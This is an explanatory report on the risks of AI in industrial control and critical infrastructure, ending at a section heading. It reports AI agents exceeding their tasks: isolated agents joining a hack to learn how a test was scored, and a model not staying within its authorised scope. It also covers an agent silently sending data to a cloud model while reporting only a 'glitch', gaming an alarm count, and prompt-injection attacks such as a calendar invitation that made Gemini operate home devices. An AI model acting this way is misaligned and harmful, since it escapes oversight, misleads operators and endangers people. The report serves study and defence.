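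Researchers in other fields have named the same effect. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on chip design, calls it the "optimization illusion". The search leaves the region covered by the training data, and a design that looked nearly perfect fails when engineers check it with a full simulation. *Employing Deep Neural Operators for PDE control by decoupling training and optimization* (2025) uses the term "cheating directions" for changes that improve the predicted result only because the model is wrong there. To prevent this, it penalises solutions that violate the physical equations, which works if those equations are known.

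Plants usually address this as the Trane system did, by penalizing settings on which several networks disagree. In the example above, a penalty of one standard deviation would leave the unfamiliar setting looking 7.5% cheaper and the familiar one 2.5% cheaper, so the controller would still choose wrongly. The penalty would have to exceed about 2.25 standard deviations. It also has to be based on an accurate estimate of the error, and networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

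Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, show how this can happen in a chemical plant. They simulated a process that makes vinyl acetate and has a single most profitable operating point, which they knew exactly. They then trained two models on measurements from the simulated plant. One kept the known mass balances and thermodynamics and used neural networks only for the reaction rates, while the other learned everything from data. Both fitted the measurements accurately, and retraining them from different random starting points barely changed their predictions. But when the researchers searched the models for the best operating point, they found many false ones. In the worst case, following the partly physical model lost close to 30% of the profit, and following the purely learned one lost more than 50%. The researchers conclude that the standard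 checks on fit and uncertainty do not show whether a model is safe to use for optimisation.

A controller can limit the damage by planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual scores when such a controller swung up a simulated two-part pendulum, probably because it planned this way. Optimisers of the kind Dake and colleagues studied replan much less often, over hours or days, and set the targets that faster controllers follow. An operator following a false optimum would see less profit than the model predicted, but the shortfall would not show which setting was better.

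### Trusting one sensor

A faulty sensor can mislead any controller. If the tank's level sensor reads half a metre low, a PID loop will overfill the tank just as a learned controller would, until the float switch closes the shut-off valve. The damage depends on how much authority the controller has and on whether anything else checks the reading.

The best-known case involved conventional software. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose seemed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded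 in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and that relying on a single sensor had left MCAS vulnerable. The pilots brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down. All 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after MCAS again acted on a false reading, and 157 people died. Ethiopian and American investigators later disagreed about why that sensor had failed.

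During development, Boeing had raised the largest single tail movement the function could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it quickly, but the Indonesian investigators found this assumption wrong. The revised software compares the two sensors, does nothing if they differ too much, and acts only once each time the angle rises.

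MCAS was a short set of rules, so investigators could read the design and see that it depended on one sensor. A learned controller may depend just as heavily on one input without anyone having decided that it should. At the Trane sites, the engineers chose 50 of 176 sensor readings as inputs and had to estimate statistically how much each one influenced the model. They also found sensors stuck on one value and others giving physically impossible readings. Software checks caught many of these faults during operation. The team discovered others only by watching closely, or after the plant had already switched from the AI to the conventional rules.

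False readings often do little harm, though. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 20 building zones for 30 days with a controller that increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. At eight times the normal sensor drift, 7% of the controller's decisions differed from those made with perfect readings, yet air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. This is partly because carbon dioxide was above the threshold 48% of the time with no control and still 41% of the time with perfect control, so a few wrong decisions could not change it much. The controller was also a fixed rule with one input, so the result may not carry over to a learned controller with dozens.

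### Configuration mistakes and bad updates

The Trane engineers found that some sensors used different units from the limits written for them. Such a mismatch can disable a limit without setting off an alarm. For example, an engineer might enter a maximum of 45 for the supply water, meaning 45°F, when the sensor reports in Celsius. Water at 15°C (59°F) would pass the check because 15 is less than 45, and the AI could save energy by sending out warm water. The engineers caught their mismatches by reviewing the data with Trane, and they turned the lessons into a checklist for the second site.

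Retraining is also an update, and it can make a working controller worse. Dake and colleagues started one model at settings that gave the correct optimum, but further training on noise-free data moved it to settings with a substantially worse one. In the Indiana house, the controller revised its model of the building every day. Its estimate of how much sunshine warmed the house began near zero and drifted below it, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. On a bright winter day, such a model would call for heat the house did not need. The researchers suggest the estimate went wrong because the controller never experimented to gather better data and the thermostat often did not deliver the planned power.

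Anyone who retrains a model therefore needs to test more than its fit to data. The Trane team combined its checks against known cooling relationships into a single score and relied largely on it to decide whether to put a new model into service.

### Decisions that arrive too late

A correct decision can do damage if it is late. Suppose that a controller removes 10% of the tank's level error every minute but receives its readings after a delay. It goes on filling after the tank has reached the target, because the old readings still show a shortage, and then it overcorrects in the other direction. For this simple loop the swings grow without limit if

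$$k \times T > \frac{\pi}{2},$$

where $k$ is the correction rate, 0.1 per minute here, and $T$ is the delay. The tank becomes unstable when the delay exceeds about 16 minutes. A controller that corrected 10% of its error every second would have only about 16 seconds.

Any controller can suffer from delay, but AI adds new sources of it. A large model takes longer to compute than a PID formula, and a cloud service needs a network connection. CISA warns that AI may miss the timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when AI takes an active part in control. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera model that runs slower than the production line it inspects, so defective products pass unchecked. Communication faults are also a problem in practice. Mulayim and colleagues cite tests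 in a commercial building where controllers often failed, more because of errors in the software connections than because of the algorithms themselves.

### How one error spreads

Many plants contain slack that stops errors from spreading. A full tank lets a town draw water for hours after a pump fails, and a spare generator covers for one that trips. Optimisers tend to use up this slack because it costs money. CISA says that relying on AI in OT increases the risk of cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions", though it does not elaborate. On a power grid, for example, a controller that minimises cost could load a line beyond its limit. The line heats up and sags, and protective equipment disconnects it. Its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. This is why the simulated controller that overloaded lines in more than a third of tests would be a poor choice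 for a real grid.

Sites that run the same model can also fail together, even if they have no physical connection. Suppose two neighbouring towns can supply each other through an emergency pipe, and the controller in each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both towns lose control on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If both run the same model and the same kind of heatwave makes it fail, they could both lose control about once in three years. Each town's record would look the same in both cases, so testing the sites separately would not reveal the difference.

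In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines and hospitals. An AI supplier that sends a new model to every customer on the same day would take a similar risk with physical equipment. Installing the model at a few sites first would reduce the risk from a bad update, but it would not help with a weakness that appears only in rare weather.

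### Gartner's prediction and the public record

In February, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that a misconfigured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, a much stronger claim than any of these experiments supports. Its analyst Wam Voster said that the next great infrastructure failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". The press release gives the example of a power network whose predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions.

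The mechanism is plausible, but the release contains no data, method or probability, and refers readers to a report for Gartner's clients. It does not define how large or long a shutdown would have to be, so people could disagree afterwards about whether the prediction came true. In the headline the event "will" happen, while Voster says only that it "may". Gartner also says that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but does not say which networks or how much authority the AI has. The prediction is best treated as a warning from a company that sells advice on the subject.

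Gartner gives no case in which AI control has shut down infrastructure. CISA's list of AI risks in OT includes false alarms and facts invented by language models, but no such shutdown. The failures in the field trials described here were small, such as a cold house, some unnecessary cooling and automatic returns to the old controller. The research teams that reported them had a reason to publish their difficulties. Utilities publish much less, and an outage that began with a learned controller could be publicly attributed to a faulty sensor or a wrong setting. Telling these causes apart would require a record of the model's inputs, its commands and the version running.

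## Can AI agents built on language models be trusted with control?

The learned controller at Yokkaichi takes in sensor readings and outputs positions for two valves. It cannot open a third valve or send an email, however badly it performs. An agent built on a language model is much less restricted in what it can do.

Suppose the water company asks an agent why the town's tank runs low at night. The agent might search the maintenance tickets, read the pump manual, query the historian and then request a change to the pump schedule. No engineer wrote that sequence in advance. The agent can do whatever its tools allow, so a company that gives it a command line on a control-room computer lets it do anything that computer can do.

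This makes agents hard to test. An engineer can run a two-valve controller through most of its possible readings in simulation, but can't test an agent on every sentence a contractor might type into a ticket. An agent that answers a ticket well once may also answer the same ticket differently the next time.

### Where agents are entering plants

Most of the commercial activity is in engineering offices. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) names chat assistants from Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R that write and explain PLC code. The researchers work for ABB, a large supplier of control systems, which is building their code generator into its products. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-writing agent that the robot maker KUKA uses in its programming software.

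Other agents are meant for the control room. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) review research on assistants that answer operators' questions from company documents and on agents that supervise production lines. Their own agents diagnose a fault and propose how to recover from it. Agents that issue commands to a working plant are still mainly a subject of research.

An assistant that answers questions can only advise, but control logic that a language model writes has the highest level of authority once someone loads it into a PLC. This risk is easy to overlook because the code is generated at a desk. The quality of the code and of the checks on it therefore matters a great deal.

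### How good is the PLC code?

ABB's own test gave the best results. Koziolek and colleagues had GPT-5 turn 65 written specifications, drawn from ten imaginary plants, into control diagrams. The model got 98.6% of the main connections and 168 of 173 alarm values right. The researchers scored the diagrams against expert-reviewed ones, but did not score the connecting logic between the main blocks because engineers can write it in many valid ways. That logic includes timers and interlocks, which are rules such as "stop the inflow if the level is high", and mistakes in it are hard to spot.

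Tests that run the generated code produce lower scores than checks that it compiles (can be translated automatically into runnable code). Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, ran generated programs beside correct reference programs and compared every output after every scan (one pass through a PLC's control cycle). Across 301 tasks, eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% matched the reference throughout. When the models wrote code directly, they succeeded on 87% of tasks whose reference program had 20 lines or fewer and on 49% of those with more than 80.

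One failure shows why the researchers checked every scan. A program by GPT-4o was supposed to shift a row of on/off values by one place, but copied the first value into every place. Two scans later a reset cleared the row, and the final output was correct. Checking only the final scan would have passed 98 of the 157 faulty programs that the team examined closely. In a plant, a wrong output that lasts two scans might have no effect, or might start a pump against a closed valve.

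Even correct-looking commands can fail if the machine takes longer than the program assumes. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected programs written by language models to simulated factory equipment. In one example, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The models did well on tasks with a single job, but on the hardest tasks, where independent jobs shared equipment, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 25% of cases. Its programs also broke a safety rule in 65% of the hardest cases that involved positioning machinery, and in 32% of those that involved moving materials.

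Tu and colleagues tested how well generated code fits into a larger existing project. Their agent reads the project, writes the code, compiles it, runs it, and repairs what fails. In one task, based on a refinery, the specification required a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. The agent's first version compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases. A test run exposed the error, and the agent fixed it.

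The table shows how GPT-5.5, which all three teams tested, scored under each check. The tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

| What the check required | Test | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | Chen and colleagues | 97% |
| Its outputs match a reference at every scan | Chen and colleagues | 84% |
| A formal checker confirms at least 80% of the required properties | Tu and colleagues, with their repair loop | 82% |
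| Its outputs match a reference inside a full project | Tu and colleagues, with their repair loop | 65 out of 100 |
| Simulated equipment completes the task, single job | Kim and colleagues | 84% |
| Simulated equipment completes the task, several jobs sharing equipment | Kim and colleagues | 25% |

Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.5 and may score higher. The checks also have faults. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark and found defects in the answer keys of 43, which casts doubt on results that other researchers reported on the original version. The formal checker, a program that tries to prove that code has a given property, reached no conclusion on any of 174 properties of programs that used a common type of timer. Tu and colleagues counted such cases as failures, so their score understates the code's quality. Kim and colleagues'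 simulator has never been compared with physical equipment.

KUKA reports that agent assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45% in several internal projects. Tu and colleagues, some of whom work at KUKA, do not explain how the company measured the reduction.

### Agents that operate equipment

The idea of using a language model as a controller is a few years old. Vyas and colleagues report that, in a 2023 study by Song and colleagues, a language model chose heating and cooling settings about as well as a reinforcement learning controller. Recent work mostly uses agents to respond to faults, because ordinary automation handles normal operation well but operators have to improvise when something breaks.

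Vyas and colleagues tested their agents on two simulated processes. One mixes liquids in batches, where recovery means choosing a sequence of steps. The other is a stirred chemical reactor under PID control, where recovery means changing setpoints. When a monitor detects a fault, one agent plans a route back to a safe state and another turns the plan into commands. Software then runs the commands on a simulation of the plant and checks the result against the interlocks and operating limits. If a plan fails, the agents produce another. If none passes within a set time, a conventional safety system takes over. Vyas and colleagues report that even two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, found valid recoveries quickly enough for both processes.

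This is encouraging, but the simulation has to match a plant that has just broken. If a valve is stuck half open but shut in the simulation, a bad plan can pass. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) also uses a simulation to test each move first, and has the same weakness.

Researchers mostly test these agents in simulation because, as *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes, experiments on physical hardware are still slow and take a lot of setting up. Simulated plants are also becoming more realistic. *OperAItor* (2026) combines a reactor and a distillation column with 22 alarms and 11 simulated safety functions, so researchers can see whether an agent's intervention helps the process or triggers a safety function.

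The best evidence from real devices comes from a home. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, studied three agents, each built on a different company's model, that ran lights, switches and other devices in daily use. A command took 117 milliseconds on average to produce a confirmed change, which is too fast for a person to step in. The agents kept separate copies of shared information, which gradually diverged. After forged messages appeared on their shared channel, one agent treated the whole channel as compromised and refused the operator's real commands too. A person had to restore control through a separate messaging app, a delay that might matter more in a waterworks than in a home.

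### Invented facts

A language model predicts likely text, so it can supply a likely value that is wrong. In the ABB test, the model got five alarm settings wrong by either making up a value that wasn't in the specification or missing one that was. At that rate, an engineer reviewing a plant with 1,000 alarm settings would have to find about 29 errors, each of which would look as plausible as the correct values around it.

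Filling gaps can also be useful. Koziolek and colleagues found that the model added function blocks that the specifications had omitted, and that its additions matched what a control engineer would have done. A prompt that tells the model never to fill a gap would lose this benefit.

An AI that checks its own work catches only some of its errors. In one test by Kim and colleagues, a set of agents wrote a program for handing over a workpiece and the properties used to check it. The program would not release the piece until the receiving device confirmed that it had it, but that confirmation could never come. The properties contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed the check.

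### Instructions hidden in text

A false reading from the tank's level sensor can mislead a PLC about the level, but it can't give the PLC a new task. An agent receives both its instructions and its data as text, so if a supplier's manual contains a sentence telling the reader to ignore the high-level limit, the model may treat that sentence as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call it indirect prompt injection when the instruction is in outside material, such as a document, an email, a support ticket or the output of a tool.

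Plants contain a lot of such material. Contractors write tickets, vendors send manuals, and sensor descriptions in the historian are free text that someone typed in, perhaps years ago. An intruder with no access to the control network might still be able to submit a ticket.

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can do. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database. They recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, labelling where each piece of text came from, and requiring human approval for some actions, but warn that separate defences rarely combine well. How often an injected instruction would succeed against an agent in a real plant is unclear, and even a low success rate would offer little protection if the intruder could keep submitting tickets.

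### Actions beyond the task

An agent can also exceed its task without being attacked. The clearest evidence comes from 2026 tests of agents' skills and behaviour in settings other than industrial control.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release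 of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

None of these cases shows how often a water company's own agent would misbehave. The OpenAI agents were in a test that called for hacking, which a water company would not ask of an agent that schedules pumps. The Institute found no such action in 112 of the 122 runs. The GPT-6.1 Astra case can even be read as good news, since the supplier found the problem before customers did.

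The Hugging Face case is still relevant because the agents went outside the systems they had been given in order to learn about a score. Agents doing plant work could take milder shortcuts of the same kind. An agent told to stop a recurring high-level alarm could have the faulty valve repaired, or it could raise the alarm threshold. A supervisor who only counts alarms would see no difference. A rate of 10 runs in 122 would also be high for routine work. If it applied there, an agent that handled one job a day would exceed its task about once every 12 days.

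### What confinement solves and what it costs

Many engineers would reply that nobody has to give an agent this much freedom. An agent that can only read plant data cannot carry out a command, whoever wrote it. An injected instruction could still make it give bad advice, or leak data if it can send messages out. An operator may also act on facts the agent has invented.

A second option is to let the agent propose commands and have fixed code decide which ones go through. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, built such a system to defend network gateways. Its agents suggest combinations of ten approved defences, and fixed code rejects any combination whose defences conflict or use too much computing power. Hostile input may distort the suggestions, but it can't add a defence outside the approved ten. In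 tests with replayed attack traffic, the system never activated a conflicting combination.

A list of approved actions guarantees only that each action is allowed. Any sensible list would include opening the tank's inlet valve, but doing so would be wrong if the pipe beyond the valve had burst. A check that accounts for the plant's state needs a model of the plant, so the accuracy of that model matters again.

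The main drawback of limiting an agent to approved actions is that it becomes less useful in unusual situations. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), by the same group as the two simulated processes, bases its case for agents on faults that engineers' prewritten logic doesn't cover. A short list of approved actions comes from the same engineers, so it is likely to have the same gaps. A longer list covers more faults but gives the agent more ways to do harm when it makes a mistake. Someone also has to write the limits and update them as the plant changes. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging language models' advice to industrial operators, states that any deployment needs a safety review of the particular site and approval from someone accountable.

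Checking also uses up part of the time saved. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that their tool saves 94% to 96% of the labour of drawing up a control diagram, but this excludes reviewing it, which takes a median of 43 minutes per section with or without the tool. By their own estimates, drawing a section by hand takes 86 to 128 minutes, and correcting the tool's version takes about 5. Once review is included, the saving is

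$$\frac{86 - 5}{86 + 43} \approx 63\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{128 - 5}{128 + 43} \approx 72\%.$$

That is still a large saving, and it lasts only as long as engineers actually do the review.

Automated checks take more computing time. When Tu and colleagues added specification review, compiling and test runs to a model that had been writing code unaided, its score inside full projects rose from 23 to 54 out of 100, but the text it processed per task nearly quadrupled. Keeping plant data private can also mean using a lower-scoring model. KUKA runs two DeepSeek models on its own machines so that its engineering data does not have to go to an outside supplier. In the project test they scored 54 and 57, against 65 for GPT-5.5.

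Limiting an agent to read-only access is a minor drawback for the tank that runs low at night. The agent can still look through the tickets and pump records, and an operator can change the schedule in a minute. The drawback is much greater when dozens of alarms arrive at once, because a fast agent would help most then and the operator would have the least time to check what it proposes.

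## How do smart devices and AI-assisted attackers get into critical networks?

An intruder who wants to reach a water company's pumps will find it easier to start with a minor device or a supplier's account that already has access to the company's network, then find out what else they can reach from there. Intruders will rarely start with the control room, which is probably one of the company's better-defended places.

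Suppose the water company gives its air-conditioning contractor a login for sending invoices. The login works on the office network. An office computer can query the historian, which exchanges data with the SCADA system that sends setpoints to the town's tank. Three people each made a sensible decision about one connection, but together the connections created a route from the contractor to the tank that nobody intended. A system's attack surface is all the points where an intruder could try to enter or influence it, and every new connection enlarges that surface.

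### Small connections with a long reach

In the best-known case, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target in late 2013. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in February 2014 that they had entered with login details stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor in Pennsylvania. Fazio said its connection was for billing, contracts and project management, and that it did not monitor or control Target's heating or cooling remotely, although the case is often retold as a hack through the air-conditioning system. Staff of a US Senate committee concluded in 2014 that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems from the rest of its network. Target put its costs at $292 million before insurance. It confirmed that the intruders had used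 a supplier's credentials, but the exact route from there to the tills is partly a reconstruction.

The casino fish tank is a much weaker case. In 2017 Darktrace, a British company that sells network monitoring, said intruders had entered an unnamed North American casino's network through an aquarium with internet-connected sensors and sent 10 gigabytes of data to a device in Finland. Nicole Eagan, then its chief executive, said in 2018 that the intruders had taken the casino's database of big-spending gamblers. No casino has publicly confirmed the story, and nobody outside Darktrace seems to have checked it. The mechanism is believable, but the story is little evidence of how often this happens.

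At some American water utilities, intruders could reach controllers directly because they were on the public internet. In November 2023, intruders took over a PLC made by the Israeli company Unitronics at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which regulated water pressure for two townships, and put an anti-Israeli message on its screen. Staff switched to manual operation, and the authorities knew of no risk to the drinking water. CISA and other agencies blamed a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and said that the devices it attacked probably had default passwords or none. The agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, at least 34 of them in the US water sector. In Ireland, a similar attack left about 180 homes without water for two days, according to the local press. Of the cases that involve control equipment, Aliquippa is the best documented, because the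 victim was named and several governments investigated.

Some attackers get in through control systems that are open to the internet. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes two such attacks in 2025. In one, activists opened floodgates at a Norwegian dam, which operated incorrectly for some hours. In the other, activists briefly stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant. Attackers have also targeted equipment outside utilities. *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* (Yeni Şafak) mentions a French incident in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires, but gives no further details.

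Some solar inverters may come from the factory with an unwanted connection. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses, and many owners connect theirs to the internet so that the maker can monitor and update it. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take such equipment apart had found that some Chinese-made inverters contained communication parts not listed in the product documents. They had found similar parts, including cellular radios, in some batteries. Such a radio could bypass the owner's firewall. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not establish how many devices were affected, and nobody has shown that anyone used the parts for an attack. The parts could also be there because the makers use the same circuit boards in several products.

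Three people also told Reuters, in the same report, that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which set off a commercial dispute between two suppliers. If they are right, the ordinary update and support channel was enough to switch off customers' equipment, without any hidden parts.

AI assistants are the newest kind of trusted connection. *Invitation Is All You Need*, presented by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair in August 2025, showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation (a form of prompt injection) could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a Tel Aviv flat. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the lights went off, the shutters opened and the boiler came on. Gemini had permission to read the calendar and control the home, so anyone who could send an invitation could exploit both. The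 researchers had told Google in February, and Google said it had added protections and had seen no real attacks of this kind. The evidence that the attack worked is strong, but the researchers tested it only on volunteers.

### Many devices acting together

A single hijacked air conditioner is a nuisance to its owner. Thousands of them switching on in the same second would be a problem for the grid, which has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When demand jumps, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. In the first seconds, before power stations respond, it falls at a rate of roughly

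$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H} \times \frac{\Delta P}{P},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P/P$ is the jump as a share of the power the generators can supply, and $H$ measures the energy stored in the spinning machines, in seconds of full output. On a 50 Hz grid with $H$ at 4 seconds, a jump of 1% lowers the frequency by about 0.06 Hz per second, which gives power stations time to increase their output. A jump of 10% lowers it by about 0.6 Hz per second. The frequency would then reach 49 Hz, the point at which European grids start cutting off some customers automatically, in under two seconds.

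In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated this kind of attack using a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices, made up of appliances with high power use. On a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, raising demand by just 1% set off a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and left 86% of demand without power. They estimated that this would take about 210,000 air conditioners. At about a kilowatt each, that is 210 megawatts, a mild disturbance by the formula above. The simulated grid failed because the extra power overloaded lines with little spare capacity.

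Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, which modelled the grid's protective equipment in more detail, on a North American regional system with more than 5,000 connection points. The simulated attacks could split the system into separate parts or force operators' equipment to cut off some customers in a controlled way, but the protective equipment prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of attacks. The two studies used different grids and models of protection, so the second does not prove that the Polish model was wrong, but it suggests that causing a blackout with hijacked appliances is harder than the earlier figure implies. Controlled disconnection still leaves homes without electricity, and attackers could strike again the next evening.

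An attacker would also have to take control of the devices. The Mirai botnet infected about 600,000 at its peak in 2016, but these were mostly cameras, recorders and routers, which use little power and were spread around the world. Hijacking 210,000 air conditioners on one grid, one by one, is much harder. It is easier if one company can control them all. Zhan and colleagues cite a breach in February 2026 in which stolen credentials gave control over about 7,000 DJI robot vacuum cleaners. The vacuums were in thousands of homes with separate networks, but the separation gave no protection because the vacuums all trusted the same service.

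Inverters are a more serious example, since they supply power to the grid. A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV, published by the trade association SolarPower Europe, warned that compromising 3 gigawatts of solar capacity could have significant effects on Europe's grid. Grid operators in continental Europe keep reserves to cover a sudden loss of that size. If a home system produces 5 kilowatts, 3 gigawatts is about 600,000 homes. DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had well over that capacity installed. That much power would be at risk only when the sun was shining in enough places at once. SolarPower Europe also represents companies that compete with Chinese companies.

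On 29 December 2025, Russian attackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland, according to Ginter and colleagues' summary of findings by Poland's computer emergency team. The attackers had administrator rights on the firewall at each site and used them to reach the control equipment, where they wiped or corrupted the software of many devices. Some of the devices still had factory-set logins. The power stayed on, and the emergency team concluded that losing all the sites at once would have been too small a loss to affect the grid. The lasting damage may be to the equipment, because old controllers that no longer start can take weeks or months to replace if the manufacturer has stopped making them.

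### What an AI feature connects

Remote support, cloud storage and software updates all existed before the current wave of AI. A utility that already lets five suppliers log in adds a little risk with a sixth. An AI service that needs an outside connection adds much more risk at a plant whose control network has none. The questions to ask are where the data goes, who holds a copy, who can change the software and what can send commands to the control network.

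Even a supplier's honest answer to the first question can be wrong. Zhan and colleagues built their home system so that the devices' ordinary traffic stayed on the local network, then sent one agent a batch of sensor data too large for its local model. The agent's software switched to a cloud model without any notice, sending the data outside the house. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the messages between agents looked normal, but the researchers discovered the switch by recording the network traffic. A plant could prevent this by blocking outgoing connections at the firewall, but the agent would then fail on large inputs, perhaps during an emergency that produced a lot of data.

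Stored plant data can help intruders. An AI supplier that predicts pump failures needs years of pressure, flow and alarm records, which also show how the plant behaves when something goes wrong. According to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the security company Dragos has found several attacker groups taking configuration files and alarm data and working out how to disrupt physical processes. Even if a plant only sends data out through a one-way link, attackers can still steal that data from the supplier.

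An attack on a shared service can hit every customer at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. In 2025, ransomware (software that locks up computers until the victim pays) crippled a Collins Aerospace system that many airports use for check-in and boarding. Ginter and colleagues report that flights at some airports were cancelled and delayed for as long as 16 days. The attackers did not have to break into the airports' own computers. An AI supplier whose model changes setpoints at 50 waterworks would be in the same position as Collins, except that its computers could also send commands to the plants.

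Inbound access is the most dangerous of the four because it lets an attacker act. Zhan and colleagues found that the server passing messages between their agents accepted commands with no sender, commands with a false sender and old commands sent a second time. Anyone with a login to that server could have operated the devices. Digital signatures on each message would have stopped the forgeries, but the researchers found none in the open-source agent software they used. When they cut one agent's Wi-Fi, it took about 36 seconds to reconnect by another route, and nobody could monitor or stop it during that time.

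### How much AI helps an intruder

In the clearest real case so far, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, including the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach* describes how the security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work, such as writing and correcting the attack software, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data and write up results in Spanish.

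In January, when the attacker was already inside the utility's office network, Claude identified a server that connected that network to the control systems. It had not been told to look for industrial equipment. It classified the server as a valuable target and tried many passwords on its login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

Dragos concludes that the AI contributed speed and background knowledge but no new kind of attack. The attacker showed little understanding of industrial systems, and Claude supplied it within hours. That is worrying, since finding the route from office to plant used to take time and expertise. But Rahul Powar, who runs the security firm Red Sift, went further than the case supports when he claimed, in a statement in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, that generative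 AI is lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". An ordinary password that the attacker could not guess was enough to keep them out of the control system. Dragos sells security for industrial networks, so its restraint in describing the threat runs against its commercial interest and deserves some weight.

Controlled tests give a better idea of what the models can do unopposed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called Cooling Tower, in which an attack has to pass through office systems to reach OT. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck in the office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*,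 a newer version of the model became the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended site, because the test gives it a foothold in the network at the start, has no defenders and carries no penalty for setting off alarms.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a test on real hardware. The US consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, built a replica of a factory with hundreds of devices and told AI models only the boundaries of its network. The models met all eight objectives, the last of which was to take control of a robotic arm and move it. In one run, a model went from breaking in to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls, network zones and a controller that refused a command all slowed the models down, but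 they often found another way. They mostly relied on default passwords and on functions that the devices offer to anyone connected to them. One supervisory gateway already had open, logged-in connections to 14 control devices, so breaking into it gave access to all 14, much as the air-conditioning login gave access to other systems.

The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the 16 minutes would not be a fair estimate of how long an attack would take if it were uninterrupted or if staff were trying to stop it.

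### From access to physical effect

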